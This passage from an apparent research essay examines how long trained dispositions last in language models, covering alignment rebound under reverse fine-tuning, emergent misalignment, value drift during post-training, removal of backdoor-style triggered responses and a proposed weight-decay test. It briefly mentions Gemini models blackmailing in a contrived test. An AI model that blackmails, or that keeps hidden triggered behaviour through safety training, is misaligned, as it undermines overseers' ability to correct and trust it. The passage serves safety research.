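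Ji and colleagues also report experiments in which performance on the aligned behaviour fell quickly at first under further fine-tuning, then more slowly as the model approached its pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training loss in these experiments was also consistently lower when a model was trained back towards its unaligned behaviour than when it was trained towards aligned behaviour.

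This is evidence of a bias towards earlier behaviour, but weight decay is not the obvious cause, because it pulls ordinary weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values. The effect of pretraining also differs from circuit efficiency, because the amount of data used to train a behaviour does not determine the weight norm needed to represent it.

In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues found that more thoroughly aligned models returned to their earlier behaviour faster, whereas in the Llama replication, more training on a triggered response generally made it harder to remove. These results are compatible because reverse fine-tuning directly rewards the earlier behaviour, while safety training without the trigger gives little direct reason to change the triggered response. How long a disposition lasts thus depends on what the later examples test and on how deeply earlier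 training established it.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues also suggest that reversion cannot explain all emergent misalignment. They compared how harmlessly misaligned models and their pretrained versions answered the same questions. On two larger sets of questions, the average correlation between their scores was about 0.30, and in most cases the scores differed significantly. The misaligned models kept some of the pretrained pattern, but the new training data also shaped their answers.

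### Values that form early in post-training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through post-training instead of comparing only the first and last versions. They defined a model's value on a topic as its average probabilities of supporting, opposing or staying neutral. To measure these, they asked 550 questions on eleven topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change, and had GPT-4o classify five answers to each question.

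In one study, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights for three passes through either WildChat, which contains real conversations with an earlier chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. Training on WildChat raised a 3-billion-weight Llama model's average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Most of the change happened within the first tenth of training, which lasted about 6,000 steps. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.15.

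These changes reflected the datasets. Bhatia and colleagues classified 72% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals, so some of the measured neutrality may be a habit of declining to answer.

They then trained the models for three passes through standard preference datasets. They found little further change and argue that the preferred and rejected responses usually expressed similar values. The claim of little change is slightly too strong, because with one preference method the probability of supporting action on climate change rose by 0.27, more than Alpaca's effect on responses about immigration.

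To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 pairs of responses that expressed clearly different values. With these pairs, the effect depended on the training method. When the preferred responses supported immigration, direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the Llama model's probability of support by 0.53, a simpler variant called SimPO raised it by 0.15, and reinforcement learning with PPO left it unchanged. PPO included a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, and weakening this penalty allowed larger changes.

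Neither the supervised fine-tuning nor the PPO runs used weight decay. The training answers shifted the model's values early, and the values then stayed the same when later training either did not push them elsewhere or penalised change. The experiment therefore supports a role for path dependence, but doesn't test whether weight decay would simplify or remove values over time. It also measured only the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether training removed an earlier value from the weights or masked it.

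Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in two Gemini models. They compared versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning with the production versions, which had gone through all the training stages. Both versions of each model scored similarly on tests of misaligned choices, unsafe answers and cheating on programming tasks. The team warns that the result may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini. Similar scores don't show that later training left the internal representations unchanged.

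### Installed and naturally occurring dispositions

A disposition that researchers install may not behave like one that develops during ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can identify the subject from these biases. A goal learned gradually from varied data might not leave such an obvious trace.

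A natural goal that shares weights with useful circuits could be easier or harder to remove than a triggered response with its own separate weights. Sharing weights protects the goal from decay, but it also makes new training more likely to change it.

Some dispositions arise unintentionally. In emergent misalignment, researchers choose the narrow training data but do not directly train the broader behaviour. In a further update, Google DeepMind's team studied three unplanned traits that appeared in Gemini after supervised fine-tuning but not in other models: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing undesirable examples from the fine-tuning data often did surprisingly little to prevent such traits. This makes it harder to predict where a disposition comes from, but it does not show how long one lasts.

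Behavioural tests can also miss a disposition that is still present, even one that occurred naturally. Pirate training stopped the triggered response without removing the ability to produce it, and Jain and colleagues restored a lost ability by deleting neurons. A probe alone cannot show that a disposition persists, because a network can contain information it no longer uses. Stronger evidence of removal would combine internal tests with a relearning test, and compare the model with one that never had the disposition.

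A direct test of cleanup would also need to vary weight decay. Researchers could install the same disposition in two copies of a model, then train all the weights of both copies on data that neither rewards nor penalises it, one with weight decay and one without. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.1, the decay timescale is 100,000 steps, so a weight with no gradient would retain about 5% of its original size after 300,000 steps. If the copy with weight decay then relearned the disposition as slowly as a model that had never had it, while the other copy relearned it quickly, that would be good evidence that weight decay had removed the disposition.
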